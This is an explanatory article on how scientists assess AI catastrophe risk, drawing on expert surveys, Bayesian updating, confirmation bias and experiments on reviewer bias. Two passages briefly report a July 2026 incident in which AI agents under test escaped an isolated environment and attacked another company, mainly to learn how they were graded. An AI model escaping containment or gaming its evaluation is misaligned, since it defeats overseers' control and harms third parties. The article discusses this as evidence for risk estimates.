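# Preconceptions and balance in scientists' assessments of AI risk

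## How AI risk is assessed and how far experts differ

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds systems for tasks people do by thinking, such as translating, diagnosing or writing software. Some harms from these systems, such as fraud and false information, are already familiar. Some of the scientists who build them believe that later systems could kill a large part of humanity or take control of the future from humans, while others with the same training think this is far-fetched. AI risk assessment is the systematic attempt to work out what could go wrong, how likely and how bad it would be, and what people should give up to prevent it. Everyone who attempts it starts with beliefs about how technologies develop and how thinking machines would behave, and outsiders often cannot tell whether those beliefs are hard-won knowledge or prejudice.

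### The steps of an assessment

Engineers who assess a chemical plant or an aircraft follow roughly the same steps, and people who assess AI have borrowed them. They identify a hazard, which is anything that could cause harm, and trace how that harm would come about. They estimate its probability and severity. Then they compare the result with the benefits of the activity and the cost of precautions.

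Judgment enters at the very beginning, because a hazard that nobody thinks of never gets a number. It enters again when the assessor draws the path to harm. Take an AI model that could help someone make a dangerous virus. For harm to follow, a person with bad intentions has to get past the model's safeguards, the model's help has to add something to what textbooks offer, and the person has to succeed in the laboratory. The assessor gives each step a probability on the assumption that the earlier steps have happened, and multiplies:

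P(harm) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

Multiplying the probabilities greatly magnifies modest disagreements about each step. An assessor who gives each of the three steps 80% gets an overall probability of 51%. One who gives each step 20% gets 0.8%, which is 64 times lower, though both have multiplied correctly. The way an assessor maps the path also affects the result, and one who divides a single path into many steps and overlooks other routes to the same harm will underestimate the risk.

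Judging how severe a risk is takes values as well as facts, because someone has to decide how many deaths would be as bad as the loss of a democracy. Weighing risks against benefits also takes values, for instance when a technology would help some people and hurt others.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports how 272 experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk in late 2025. The organisers used the Delphi method, in which experts rate each risk anonymously, read their peers' reasoning and then revise their ratings (IDM, *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*). The panel judged that 18 of the 24 risks had more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if the world carried on as usual, and that five would still exceed 10% with practical precautions in place.

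Those startling figures depend heavily on the definition of "catastrophic". An outcome qualified if it involved more than a million deaths, more than 100 billion dollars in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. A single very bad hurricane can cost 100 billion dollars, so the figures are not a forecast of mass death. Putting those outcomes in one category was itself a judgment about severity. The panel rated only harms, so the comparison with benefits remains to be done.

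### A long record and an empty one

The probability step requires little judgment for road travel. Suppose a country's drivers cover 400 billion kilometres in a year and 2,000 people die on its roads. The rate is five deaths per billion kilometres, and chance alone would change the count by only about 2% from year to year. Two analysts with opposite feelings about cars will compute the same rate. They may still disagree about the speed limit, since that depends on how they value lives and time, but they can check each other's claims against what happened when other countries changed their limits.

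There is no such record for AI catastrophe. Even ten years of powerful AI without a disaster would, by the usual statistical standard, rule out only yearly risks above 26%, because at that level of risk ten quiet years in a row would still happen about one time in twenty. Even this overstates what the record would show, because it treats the ten years as alike although the systems would have become far more capable. Extinction is harder still to assess this way, because nobody would be left to record it, and so anyone who consults the record will find no instance of it, however high the risk was.

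The assessor therefore has to base the number on something else, such as an analogy, a theory of how advanced systems would behave, or smaller incidents. One such incident happened in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped an isolated environment and attacked another company, Hugging Face. About 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, mainly to learn how the test graded them, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. One assessor can take this for an early form of losing control of AI, and another for a badly secured test that people caught and fixed. Neither can tell from the incident alone how much to change their estimate.

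In September 2026, Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and a pioneer of the methods behind current AI, called a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate". He also said in the same interview that "nobody knows how to estimate it", as IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reports.

### What experts say when asked

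*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the largest surveys of AI researchers, run by University College London. In June and July 2024, the team emailed 99,516 researchers who had published AI papers, and it analysed 4,260 responses. Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* reports that 54% saw more benefits than risks, 33% thought the two roughly equal and 9% saw more risks. The survey also included the open question "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and the team sorted the 3,718 answers by hand. Malicious use was the most common worry, at 10.6%, followed by misuse and misinformation. Existential risk, the danger of a catastrophic or irreversible harm from advanced AI, accounted for 3.4%.

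O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers mostly see AI as a "normal" technology, whose dangers lie in how people use it. The 3% figure depends somewhat on how worries were sorted, though. They counted worries about "alignment and control" (keeping AI systems in line with human values and under human direction) as a separate category (4.0%), and the loss of human agency as another (1.0%). Combining all three would give at most 8.4%, which is about the same as misinformation and still a small minority.

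AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, surveyed AI researchers in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The project wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading AI venues. 2,052 people replied (10%), and 1,580 remained after screening. The project asked them how probable it was that future advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10% and the mean was 18.3%. Across three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) has the fullest account of the numbers.

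Three percent of researchers name existential risk as their main worry, while half put the chance of something like extinction at 10% or more. These findings hardly conflict, because each respondent can name only one main worry. A researcher who believes in a 10% chance of catastrophe some day may still name misinformation, which is certain and already here.

Among AI Impacts survey respondents, 83% said the spread of false information over the next thirty years deserved substantial or extreme concern, while only 46% said this of a powerful AI with badly set goals. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or disempowerment was still 10%. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that in the project's 2023 survey, 68.3% of respondents thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, but 48% of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance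 to extremely bad outcomes such as extinction.

In summer and autumn 2024, the Pew Research Center asked 1,013 AI experts and a sample of US adults how they felt about the increased use of AI in daily life. McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI*, found that 47% of the experts were more excited than concerned, compared with 11% of the public. Only 15% of the experts were more concerned than excited, compared with 51% of the public. The experts were also less likely to be highly worried about job losses (25%, compared with 56% of the public). But similar shares of both groups were highly worried about inaccurate information (70% of the experts and 66% of the public) and bias (55% of each). O'Donovan and colleagues similarly found that their researchers and the British public were close on harms and far apart on benefits.

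Two polls from autumn 2026 are more recent and much smaller. Between 1 and 9 October, the publication Cybernews questioned 103 people who had written or contributed to AI papers. According to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*, 37.9% saw malicious use as the main danger of the next ten years, and more than four in ten put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe this century at 10% or higher. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 48.5% expected AI to have a good long-term effect on humanity and 9.7% expected an extremely negative one.

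Over half of the 103 respondents wanted to slow or pause the most advanced work. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, takes this as a sign that unease has spread beyond safety campaigners. It may have, since only 34% preferred a slower pace in the AI Impacts survey of December 2024, before the incidents of summer 2026. But the comparison is weak evidence at best. AI Impacts surveyed different people and asked a different question, which was what global pace would make them most optimistic about the next five years. Even a perfectly random sample of 103 would also have a margin of error of nearly ten percentage points either way.

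In November 2026, the Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts how likely it was that advanced AI would cause human extinction, or a comparable permanent loss of human control over the future, before 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* summarises the replies. Three mathematics professors at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg put the chance at 60 to 80%. Others called the risk low and the evidence for it very weak, and a third group declined to give an estimate because too little is known. This third response may be the most defensible, but averages usually leave it out.

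### What the wording does

AI Impacts has tested its own survey questions for framing effects, which are changes in the answers caused by wording alone. In the 2024 survey, researchers expected an even chance by 2042 of machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than humans. When the question was instead when every occupation could be automated, the date was 2098, which is 56 years later, although the two conditions are close in meaning. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), which reviews such surveys, puts the gap in the 2023 survey at more than 69 years.

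AI Impacts assigned three versions of the extinction question to respondents at random, and its *FAQ* gives the wording. One version was general, one covered only catastrophes that result from human inability to control AI, and one covered only the next hundred years. In 2023 the median answer was 5% for the general version and 10% for one of the narrower versions. These answers are inconsistent, because the general version includes every outcome the narrower one covers and so must be at least as probable. Such estimates show that many researchers take the danger seriously, but they are too inconsistent to support much calculation.

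In a 2023 experiment, Karger and colleagues gave people examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of death by lightning, and then asked for the risk of extinction in the form "1 in X". The answers fell almost a millionfold. AI Impacts replies that only one experiment has found this, and that someone who meant a tiny number would have typed 0% or 1%, never 5%. This reply addresses people who round, but it works less well for people who have no number in mind until the form of the question suggests one.

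### Who didn't answer

Nine out of ten people whom AI Impacts invited to its survey in 2024 did not reply. The 51% of respondents who put the risk at 10% or higher were about 760 people, under 4% of everyone invited. The true share among those invited would be about 4% if all the nonrespondents thought the risk negligible, and about 96% if they all shared the worry. Both extremes are implausible, but any estimate between them depends on an assumption about the people who did not reply.

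AI Impacts has good grounds for its assumption. It described the topic in its invitation only as "the future of AI progress", it paid respondents, and in 2023 about 95% of those who answered at least one question finished the survey. The best evidence is that researchers who had thought little about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same 5% median as everyone else in 2023, so campaigners cannot have produced that figure. The rise to 10% in 2024 is less certain. The response rate had dropped from 15% to 10%, and only 51% of answers were 10% or higher, so two respondents in a hundred could have brought the median back below 10%.

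The London survey offers weaker evidence that its respondents are representative. The London team reports a response rate of 7.6%, but this counts everyone who started the survey; the responses it analysed amount to 4.3% of the invitations. The team accepts that people who choose to answer such questions are unlikely to be typical. It also objects that AI Impacts, an organisation focused on existential risk, treats researchers as oracles and hides their uncertainty behind probabilities. AI Impacts objects in turn that the London team reports no effort to measure who did not respond. Both complaints seem fair. Selection could also bias the results in either direction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that such surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about their field, and Portfolio reports that staff of the leading AI companies are probably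 underrepresented in the AI Impacts sample because those companies now publish less.

None of this fully explains the disagreement. The Nordic experts were all given the same definition, and their answers still ranged from low to 80%. Some of them may know things that others don't, since work inside the companies often stays unpublished. O'Donovan and colleagues found that among researchers who think artificial general intelligence (a system about as capable as a human across most tasks) is inevitable, 5% named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who do not think so. For hype, the figures were 2% and 10%. This correlation has several possible explanations. The belief that such a system is inevitable may have come first and influenced how the researchers interpreted everything they read afterwards, or they may have reached it from good evidence. A survey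 that collects only conclusions cannot distinguish between these explanations, though a smaller survey, of 111 AI experts, looked at the underlying beliefs directly. When two competent scientists put the probability of the same catastrophe at 1% and at 70%, they may have seen different evidence or started from different beliefs, or at least one of them may be biased.

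## When a prior belief is legitimate and when it distorts

An outsider can check how a scientist moved from a prior belief about AI risk to a current estimate, whether that estimate is 1% or 70%. Bayes' rule specifies exactly how evidence should change a belief, and some common ways of breaking it produce errors large enough to calculate.

### Prior, preconception, bias and motive

A prior is the probability a person gives a claim before considering a particular piece of evidence, so the estimate a researcher reaches after reading one paper is her prior for the next. A preconception is any belief she holds before the assessment begins, whether it comes from thirty years in a laboratory or from a film. "Computers only do what people program them to do" and "whatever is smartest ends up in charge" are both preconceptions about AI, but neither is a bias just because she held it beforehand.

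Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek, read or remember evidence in ways that favour what one already believes. Brody, Friston and colleagues (2026), in *The adaptive nature of confirmation bias*, trace the term to the psychologist Peter Wason, who observed around 1960 that people prefer evidence that could confirm a hypothesis to evidence that could refute it. Motivated reasoning is reasoning steered by the conclusion a person wants to reach. It often accompanies confirmation bias, but each can occur without the other. A researcher who expects and dreads an AI catastrophe may notice every alarming paper and skip the dull ones, which is confirmation bias towards a conclusion she does not want to be true. A newcomer with no opinion, whose job depends on a model passing its safety review, can persuade himself that the model is safe, which is motivated reasoning without an earlier belief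 to confirm.

Motivated reasoning is very hard to detect from outside. Little (2021), in *Directional motives and different priors are observationally equivalent*, shows that in one natural model of belief formation, every person with a motive has a "Fully Bayesian Equivalent", an unbiased person with a different prior who ends up with identical beliefs whatever the evidence. If that model is roughly right, a critic who points only to a colleague's dismissal of a study has not yet shown that the colleague's reasoning is motivated.

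### The rule for changing one's mind

Bayes' rule is the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence. It is simplest in odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 20% is odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. For a claim H and evidence E:

P(H given E) / P(not H given E) = [P(E given H) / P(E given not H)] × [P(H) / P(not H)]

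The term on the left is the new odds, the middle term is the likelihood ratio, and the last term is the prior odds. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

Suppose two researchers, Nadia and Tom, are assessing the claim that a certain type of AI model will deceive the people who oversee it. Nadia's prior is 20% and Tom's is 0.1%. They agree that a laboratory's test comes out positive 60% of the time if the claim is true and 20% of the time if it is false, so a positive result has a likelihood ratio of 3. The test comes out positive. Nadia's odds go from 0.25 to 0.75, a probability of about 43%. Tom's odds go from 1/999 to 3/999, a probability of about 0.3%.

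Tom and Nadia were 20 percentage points apart before the test and are now 43 points apart, and neither has made a mistake. Tom tripled his odds exactly as Nadia did, though to a spectator he seems to have ignored the result. Her odds are still 250 times his, as they were before the test. *Belief patterns with information processing* (2024) points out that people whose beliefs move in the same direction can grow further apart in this way without polarizing.

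More evidence of the same kind would eventually bring them together, though it would make the gap much worse first:

| Positive results so far | Nadia | Tom | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0.1% | 20 |
| 1 | 43% | 0.3% | 43 |
| 4 | 95% | 7.5% | 88 |
| 7 | 99.8% | 69% | 31 |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 98% | 2 |

The later rows assume that the results are independent. Ten runs of a test with the same hidden flaw would provide little more evidence than one run, and most bodies of evidence about AI are uncomfortably close to that. A prior of exactly zero would stay at zero in every row, because zero times any likelihood ratio is zero. If someone calls a catastrophe impossible or certain, no evidence can change their estimate.

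Tom doesn't break the rule by starting with a low estimate. A sensible doctor still doubts a claimed herbal cure for cancer after one favourable trial, because so many earlier cures have failed. A prior is legitimate when it rests on something other than the evidence being assessed and is counted only once.

### Moving in opposite directions

Nadia and Tom moved in the same direction, but two people who see the same evidence can each become more certain of opposite views. Psychologists have often treated this as irrational. Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014) argue in *Belief polarization is not always irrational* that it can be rational.

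The simplest example is a half-finished chess game between Smith and Jones. Alice and Bob glance at the board and agree that white is winning. Alice believes Smith is playing white, so she becomes more confident that Smith is the better player. Bob believes Jones is playing white and concludes the opposite. Both reason well, but from different assumptions about who is playing white. If they had agreed on that, the board would have had the same likelihood ratio for both of them, and their beliefs could only have moved in the same direction.

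Jern and colleagues apply this to the best-known experiment on polarization, which Lord, Ross and Lepper published in 1979. Supporters and opponents of the death penalty read two fictional studies, one finding that it deters crime and one finding that it doesn't, and each side became more convinced of its view. Jern and colleagues assume that researchers lean towards the result they expect, so studies mostly get the right answer when the experts' consensus is right but split evenly when it is wrong. Two conflicting studies therefore suggest that the consensus is wrong. Alice might put the chance that the death penalty deters crime at 80% and Bob might put it at 20%, with each believing that most experts disagree with them. Under the probabilities that Jern and colleagues chose, after reading both studies Alice should go up to about 88% and Bob down to about 12%.

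This works only because Alice and Bob have opposite beliefs about what experts think. At most one of them can be right, and a survey of experts could settle the question. In many disputes that look hopeless, the real disagreement is probably also about a background fact that neither side has mentioned.

A 1991 study by Plous looked at a topic closer to AI. Supporters and opponents of nuclear power read the same description of a real breakdown that operators had safely contained. Supporters became more certain that nuclear power is safe, and opponents became more certain that it is not. Jern and colleagues suggest that supporters expected breakdowns and judged safety by whether they were contained, whereas opponents thought a safe plant would not break down at all. *Rational Irrationality* uses models of this type to simulate polarization over climate change. The escape of OpenAI's test agents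 in July 2026 could divide people in the same way.

Jern and colleagues say that their explanations are only possible ones and that the people in the old experiments may have made no such assumptions, so the argument may not excuse them. When they generated problems of this kind at random, perfect reasoners moved in opposite directions in roughly 5 to 12% of cases, so this is not a fluke. They also ran an experiment in which 417 people diagnosed a fictional patient from two contradictory test results, and found that people respond to the structure of a problem but many still get it wrong. In one version, the background figures made one result look like a mistake, so a good reasoner should have become more certain, and 43% did, compared with 22% in a control group. In another version, a good reasoner should have become less certain, and 63% did, compared with 39%. These figures come from the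 groups that also had to say which test was more likely to be accurate.

Genuine polarization may also be rarer than the famous experiment suggests. *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* (1996) finds that people infrequently polarize after reading mixed evidence, and that some who appear to polarize have no firm view and are still forming one.

Good reasoners can move further apart after seeing the same evidence. Danenberg (2025), in *Bayesian Polarization*, gives an example with two political questions. One voter thinks the liberal answer has a 62.5% chance of being best on each question, and another thinks it has a 37.5% chance. When they learn that the two questions have the same answer, but not which answer it is, the first voter rises to 75% on both questions and the second falls to 25%. Such a gap can survive endless further evidence only if that evidence fits some rival possibility exactly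 as well as it fits the truth. Otherwise, both voters would eventually reach the truth. A long record like the one for road travel would soon rule out the rival possibility, but there is no such record for AI catastrophe.

Rational polarization is a decent defence for scientists who can name the background belief that makes them read the evidence differently, but a much weaker one for those who can't.

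### Finding real flaws on one side only

The Princeton philosopher Thomas Kelly (2008), in *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization*, describes how people can go wrong even when each of their judgments is correct. He starts from the finding that people give unwelcome evidence more attention rather than ignoring it. Edwards and Smith (1996) found in two experiments that people spend longer scrutinizing arguments against their beliefs and then judge them weaker.

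Kelly rejects the dogmatist's reasoning that, because his view is true, any evidence against it must be misleading and need not be examined. But someone who closely reads a study that challenges their view and discovers that its comparison groups differed has found a real fault, whatever they hoped to find. Similarly, if a state with the death penalty has fewer murders than its neighbour, an opponent of the penalty will look for some other cause, and if she finds a plausible one, she is right to be less impressed by the statistic. Kelly notes that scientists also spend far more effort on results that don't fit the accepted theory than on results that do, and it would be odd to call science unreasonable for this.

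The welcome studies had faults too, but nobody looked for them. Suppose a researcher who fears AI reads ten alarming papers and ten reassuring ones. Each sound paper has a likelihood ratio of 3 in favor of its conclusion, and three papers in each set have a fatal flaw that only a careful reader would catch. She reads the reassuring papers carefully and correctly throws out three, but takes the alarming ones at face value. That leaves ten alarming papers against seven reassuring ones, and the three extra papers multiply her odds by 27. If she began at 1%, she ends at 21%. If she had read both sets with the same care, she would have thrown out three from each and stayed at 1%. A researcher who checked only the alarming papers would be wrong by the same factor in the other direction.

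Kelly concludes that someone who doesn't know this is happening may still be reasonable, since she believes what her evidence supports. But anyone who knows about the tendency should suspect that her evidence is a biased sample and be less confident in her long-held beliefs. He gives no figure, but the example suggests that the correction could be large. Most scientists who assess AI risk have had years to build up a one-sided stock of good objections.

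### Selective counting

The damage is much worse when people leave out results solely because of the conclusion they support. A person who starts at 1% and sees five alarming results, each with a likelihood ratio of 3, and five reassuring ones, each with a ratio of 1/3, should stay at 1% because the results cancel out exactly. If she ignores the reassuring results, her odds rise by a factor of 3⁵, or 243, and she ends at about 71%. If she ignores the alarming ones, she ends at about 0.004%.

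Two intelligent people who have read the same ten papers could reach these two final estimates, and each could cite five solid results. Each could also think the other a fanatic. Even if she counts every result, giving the reassuring ones half their proper weight, so that two count as one, would still leave her at about 14%, which is fourteen times too high.

One sign of selective counting is that the order of the evidence affects the conclusion. Under Bayes' rule, order makes no difference, because multiplying the odds by 3 and then by 1/3 gives the same result as multiplying by 1/3 and then by 3. Kelly imagines a dogmatist who consults two equally reliable authorities who contradict each other. He believes whichever one he visits first and dismisses the other as misleading, even if he started with the first only because that office was closer to his home.

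People can also select evidence by its source, which is easier to mistake for prudence. *Scientific Polarization* (2017) models a community of scientists who share their evidence but trust a colleague's results less the further the colleague's beliefs are from their own. If trust falls quickly enough with distance, the community splits into stable camps that stop influencing each other. If trust falls more gradually, the camps eventually converge, but so slowly that for practical purposes they stay apart. Researchers who worry about AI catastrophe and researchers who think the worry is silly might easily end up like this, with each side discounting the other's papers because of who wrote them.

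There is a case for choosing sources that lean towards one's own view. Brody and colleagues consider someone choosing a newspaper to learn where energy prices are heading. In their model, the reader minimizes the chance of a wrong conclusion by choosing a newspaper that leans towards the view they already find more likely. The result uses the mathematics of quantum probability and depends on the sources' reports having no joint probability distribution. It isn't obvious that safety tests and research papers meet this condition. Even if they do, the argument applies only to choosing which source to consult next, and doesn't justify discarding a result after seeing it.

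### Double counting

Someone can consider every result and still go wrong by counting a prior belief twice. People are usually right to be suspicious of surprising studies. The mistake is to discount the evidence because it is surprising and then weigh the discounted evidence against the same prior.

Take a claim that a researcher puts at 10%, and a new study that she thinks is 80% likely to be reliable. A reliable study finds the effect with probability 0.9 if the claim is true and 0.1 if it is false. An unreliable study is a coin toss and finds the effect with probability 0.5 either way. The study finds the effect. Imagine 1,000 situations like this one. The study would find the effect in 244 of them:

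| | Reliable study | Unreliable study |
|---|---|---|
| Claim true | 72 | 10 |
| Claim false | 72 | 90 |

The claim is true in 82 of the 244 cases, so the researcher should now give it a probability of about 34%. If she had been sure the study was reliable, she would have given it 50%. Her estimate therefore already includes a justified 16-point reduction for her doubts about the study's quality.

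In the same table, the study is reliable in 144 of the 244 cases, which lowers the estimate of its reliability from 80% to 59%. This drop is legitimate too, because an improbable finding is some reason to doubt the study that reports it.

Double counting happens when she takes the 59% as a reason to trust the study less and recalculates its likelihood ratio, which falls from about 4.6 to 2.8. She then applies the new ratio to her original 10% and ends at about 24%. But the study looked less trustworthy only because she found its conclusion unlikely, and she had already allowed for that in the 10%.

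Counting a prior twice protects any strong belief, whether alarmed or calm. A researcher who puts the danger at 90% and reads an equally good study that finds nothing should lower that estimate to 66%. If they count their prior twice, they lower it only to 76%. Someone who does this with every unwelcome study will feel rigorous but change their mind far more slowly than the evidence warrants.

Lord, Ross and Lepper made a similar point when they discussed their death penalty experiment. They accepted that people may rate a study lower because it contradicts what they have good reason to believe. The mistake, they thought, was to then use the discounted evidence to strengthen the belief that had justified the discount. Jern and colleagues reply that this isn't always a mistake, and the table supports them. A correct calculation revises the claim and the study's reliability together, each in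 light of the other. But they agree that a person who decides a study is spurious and then discards it completely will become overconfident. The difference is whether she does one joint calculation or two separate ones. Brody and colleagues mention a 2024 model by Pilgrim and others in which confirmation bias arises because people treat their beliefs and the reliability of their sources as independent, which seems to be much the same mistake.

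### Tests a scientist can apply

Nobody calculates likelihood ratios while reading the news, and few scientists do it for papers. There are rougher checks that take less effort.

One way to check whether a prior belief is distorting a judgment is to ask whether one would accept the same method had the result been the opposite. The idea goes back to *Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984), which proposed that several biases come from failing to consider possibilities that conflict with one's current beliefs. A reader who rejects a reassuring study because it tested only three models should ask whether she would have rejected an alarming study of three models. If not, the number of models isn't her real reason. The question works best if she answers it before she knows the result, and experiments on reviewers who judge unwelcome findings suggest why that matters.

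The question has to be about particular faults, though, because an honest reasoner may have more overall trust in a result she expected. In the double-counting example, the researcher was right to trust the study at 59% after a surprising result, and would have been right to trust it at 87% if it had found nothing. But she can't call a sample too small for one conclusion and large enough for the other when both need the same precision.

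Another check is to ask what result would have moved one's estimate the other way. A positive result on the laboratory's test for deception raises Nadia's estimate from 20% to 43%, and a negative one would have lowered it to 11%. She had put the chance of a positive result at 28% and of a negative one at 72%. Weighted by these chances, the two possible new estimates average 20%, which is where she started. Under Bayes' rule this average always equals the starting estimate, so if one outcome would raise it, the other must lower it.

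Some arguments about AI fail this check. One person says that a model which misbehaves in testing is dangerous, and that one which behaves well is hiding its intentions. Another takes misbehaviour as proof that the safety process catches problems, and good behaviour as proof that there were none to catch. Both grow more confident whatever the test shows. Jern and colleagues compare this to a gambler who becomes surer that a roulette wheel favours red whether the ball lands on red, black or green, and they note that no set of background beliefs can make it rational. Good behaviour may be slight evidence of concealment in a capable model, but anyone who believes that has to accept that open misbehaviour would be slight evidence against concealment.

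Dorst (2023) argues in *Rational Polarization* that, on the standard assumptions, groups of people who can predict that their beliefs will harden are irrational, even if they have different background beliefs of the kind Jern and colleagues describe. Dorst would rather give up those assumptions than conclude that ordinary people are irrational. Still, a scientist who already knows which way next year's evidence will shift her beliefs has a strong reason to revise them now, or to ask what is wrong with how she reads that evidence.

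A third check is to ask whether I would have reached the same conclusion had I read the papers in reverse order. Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, tested the effect of order using American ballot propositions. Some participants learned which party's politicians backed a proposal before they read the arguments for and against it, and others learned it afterwards. The order made no difference, a surprisingly good result for partisan voters. In a second study, participants were randomly assigned to argue for or against a proposal. When they learned their side after reading the information, those who argued in favour were about 7% more likely to say they would vote for it than those who argued against. When they learned their side before reading, the difference was nearly 12%.

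The study used online volunteers and fairly neutral proposals, so the finding may not apply to scientists who have thought about AI for years. If it does, those most at risk are people who spend their time arguing about AI in public, on either side. They could protect themselves a little by writing down what they think of a study before considering how to use it.

The obvious weakness of these checks is that the person who might be biased also judges the answers. Outsiders can sometimes do better by designing evidence that has only one correct response. Thaler (2020) did this in *The Fake News Effect*. As Little and Nunnari describe the experiment, he asked people to estimate some quantity so that they thought the truth was equally likely to be above or below their estimate. He then gave them a message saying that the truth was higher, or lower, and asked whether they believed the source.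 Since participants considered both messages equally likely, neither should have affected their trust, but they put more trust in the messages they liked. It is hard to see how anyone could design such a clean test for the probability of an AI catastrophe.

None of these checks can detect a possibility that nobody has thought of. Kelly points out that how strongly evidence supports a theory depends on which rival theories a person knows about, so a scientist may handle all her evidence fairly and still be wrong because she hasn't thought of the right explanation. The checks also can't detect a badly founded prior. Tom would accept the laboratory's method whatever it found, he can say which result would have lowered his estimate, and he would reach 0.3% whatever order he took the evidence in. He would pass whether his 0.1% came from a careful study of past technologies or a remark he heard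 at a conference, and so would Nadia with her 20%. To find out which of them is nearer the truth, someone has to ask where those two numbers came from.

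## Experiments on scientists' bias and its remedies

Experiments can test how scientists' prior beliefs affect their judgment of evidence, though not where those beliefs came from. Some experimenters show the same study to people with opposite views. Others show similar people two versions of a study that differ only in the result. They then compare the ratings. People with different priors can reasonably differ in how far they trust a study, so the most informative experiments include something that everyone ought to judge alike, such as an arithmetic error.

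### Students and the death penalty

Lord, Ross and Lepper surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates for their 1979 death penalty experiment and picked 24 firm supporters and 24 firm opponents. The students read the two conflicting studies one at a time. For each one, they first read a card with the result and said how far it had changed their minds, then read a description of the method with some criticisms and rated the study's quality from −8 to 8.

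Guess and Coppock (2020) report the original figures. Supporters of the death penalty rated the study that found a deterrent effect at 1.5 and the other at −1.6. Opponents rated both studies negatively, but gave a lower rating to the one that contradicted their view (−2.1, against −0.3 for the other). Supporters reported becoming 1.5 points more in favour of the death penalty, and opponents 1.7 points more against it.

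At first, when the students had seen only a study's result, both groups moved towards it. Even opponents shifted 0.4 points towards the death penalty after reading that it deters murder. After they had read the study's method and criticisms of the study, opponents reported a shift of 0.9 points against the death penalty. They seem to have resisted the finding only once the experimenters had given them something to argue with.

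Guess and Coppock gave the same materials to 118 people online in 2014 and got very similar ratings, but they reject the famous conclusion that mixed evidence polarizes people. Every student in the original experiment read both studies, so there was no comparison group, and the students themselves judged how much their views had changed. When Guess and Coppock randomly assigned people to different amounts of evidence for and against, supporters and opponents both moved in the direction of the evidence. They add that no replication has found polarization using the more direct method of measuring opinions before and after.

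People can evidently rate an unwelcome study less favorably and still learn from it. The psychologist Stephanie Anglin found that when the evidence is strong, people are more willing to change their beliefs than earlier research implied, according to HWS News' *Conflicting Evidence May Not Change Minds but Strong Evidence Can* (2025).

### Reviewers and an impossible number

Students may be easier to sway than professionals. In *Publication Prejudices*, Mahoney (1977) tested 75 guest reviewers of a journal devoted to behaviourist psychology, which uses rewards to shape behaviour. He sent them a short manuscript about a fictional experiment on whether children who get prizes for solving puzzles later lose interest in puzzles. Critics of behaviourism said they do, and behaviourists firmly denied it.

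The introduction and method were the same in every copy. In one version the results favoured rewards, and in another Mahoney swapped the labels on the curves so that the results went against rewards. A third group of reviewers saw no results. He got 67 reviews back. The ratings below run from 0 to 6, and the last column shows how many reviewers noticed an accidental mistake in the manuscript, which said that eight children had been divided into groups of three.

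| Version | Quality of method | Scientific contribution | Recommendation to publish | Noticed the mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Results favour rewards | 4.2 | 4.3 | 3.2 | 3 of 12 |
| Results go against rewards | 2.4 | 2.4 | 1.8 | 10 of 14 |
| No results shown | 3.4 | 4.5 | 3.4 | 5 of 14 |

The last column is the best evidence of bias in the experiment, because beliefs about rewards have no bearing on whether eight divides by three. But it rests on only 26 reviewers, and two or three different readers could have changed it a good deal. Reviewers who saw no results caught the mistake about as rarely as those who liked the results, although they lacked one clue, a table in the results showing twelve children. So the gap probably came more from the unwelcome result making reviewers alert than from the welcome one making them careless.

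Two other groups received a paper with ambiguous results. The discussion presented these results as favourable to rewards in one group's version and as unfavourable in the other's. Both groups mostly rejected the paper. Reviewers who read the same version also disagreed with one another. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance, their agreement about the method was 0.03, but they had predicted 0.69. Even without bias, then, whether a paper was accepted would have depended heavily on who reviewed it.

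Mahoney inferred the reviewers' beliefs from the journal they worked for rather than asking them. Reviewers may also prefer positive findings in general. In an experiment by Emerson and colleagues, summarised in EASE's *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010), 210 reviewers for two orthopaedic journals read a clinical trial that reported either a benefit or no difference. They found more errors in the no-difference version and scored its methods lower, although the methods were identical. But that preference can't explain much of the gap Mahoney found, because his unfavourable version also reported a clear difference, one that went against the behaviourist view.

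Koehler (1993), in *The Influence of Prior Beliefs on Scientific Judgments of Evidence Quality*, measured participants' beliefs in one study and selected participants for their beliefs in another. In the first, 297 advanced science graduate students rated research reports and judged those that agreed with their beliefs to be better. The effect was larger among students with stronger beliefs. According to Ersby (2013), in *Koehler's influence on my prior beliefs*, Koehler found scientists in open conflict for the second study by taking addresses from parapsychological and sceptical organisations. These scientists also favoured research on extrasensory perception that agreed with their beliefs.

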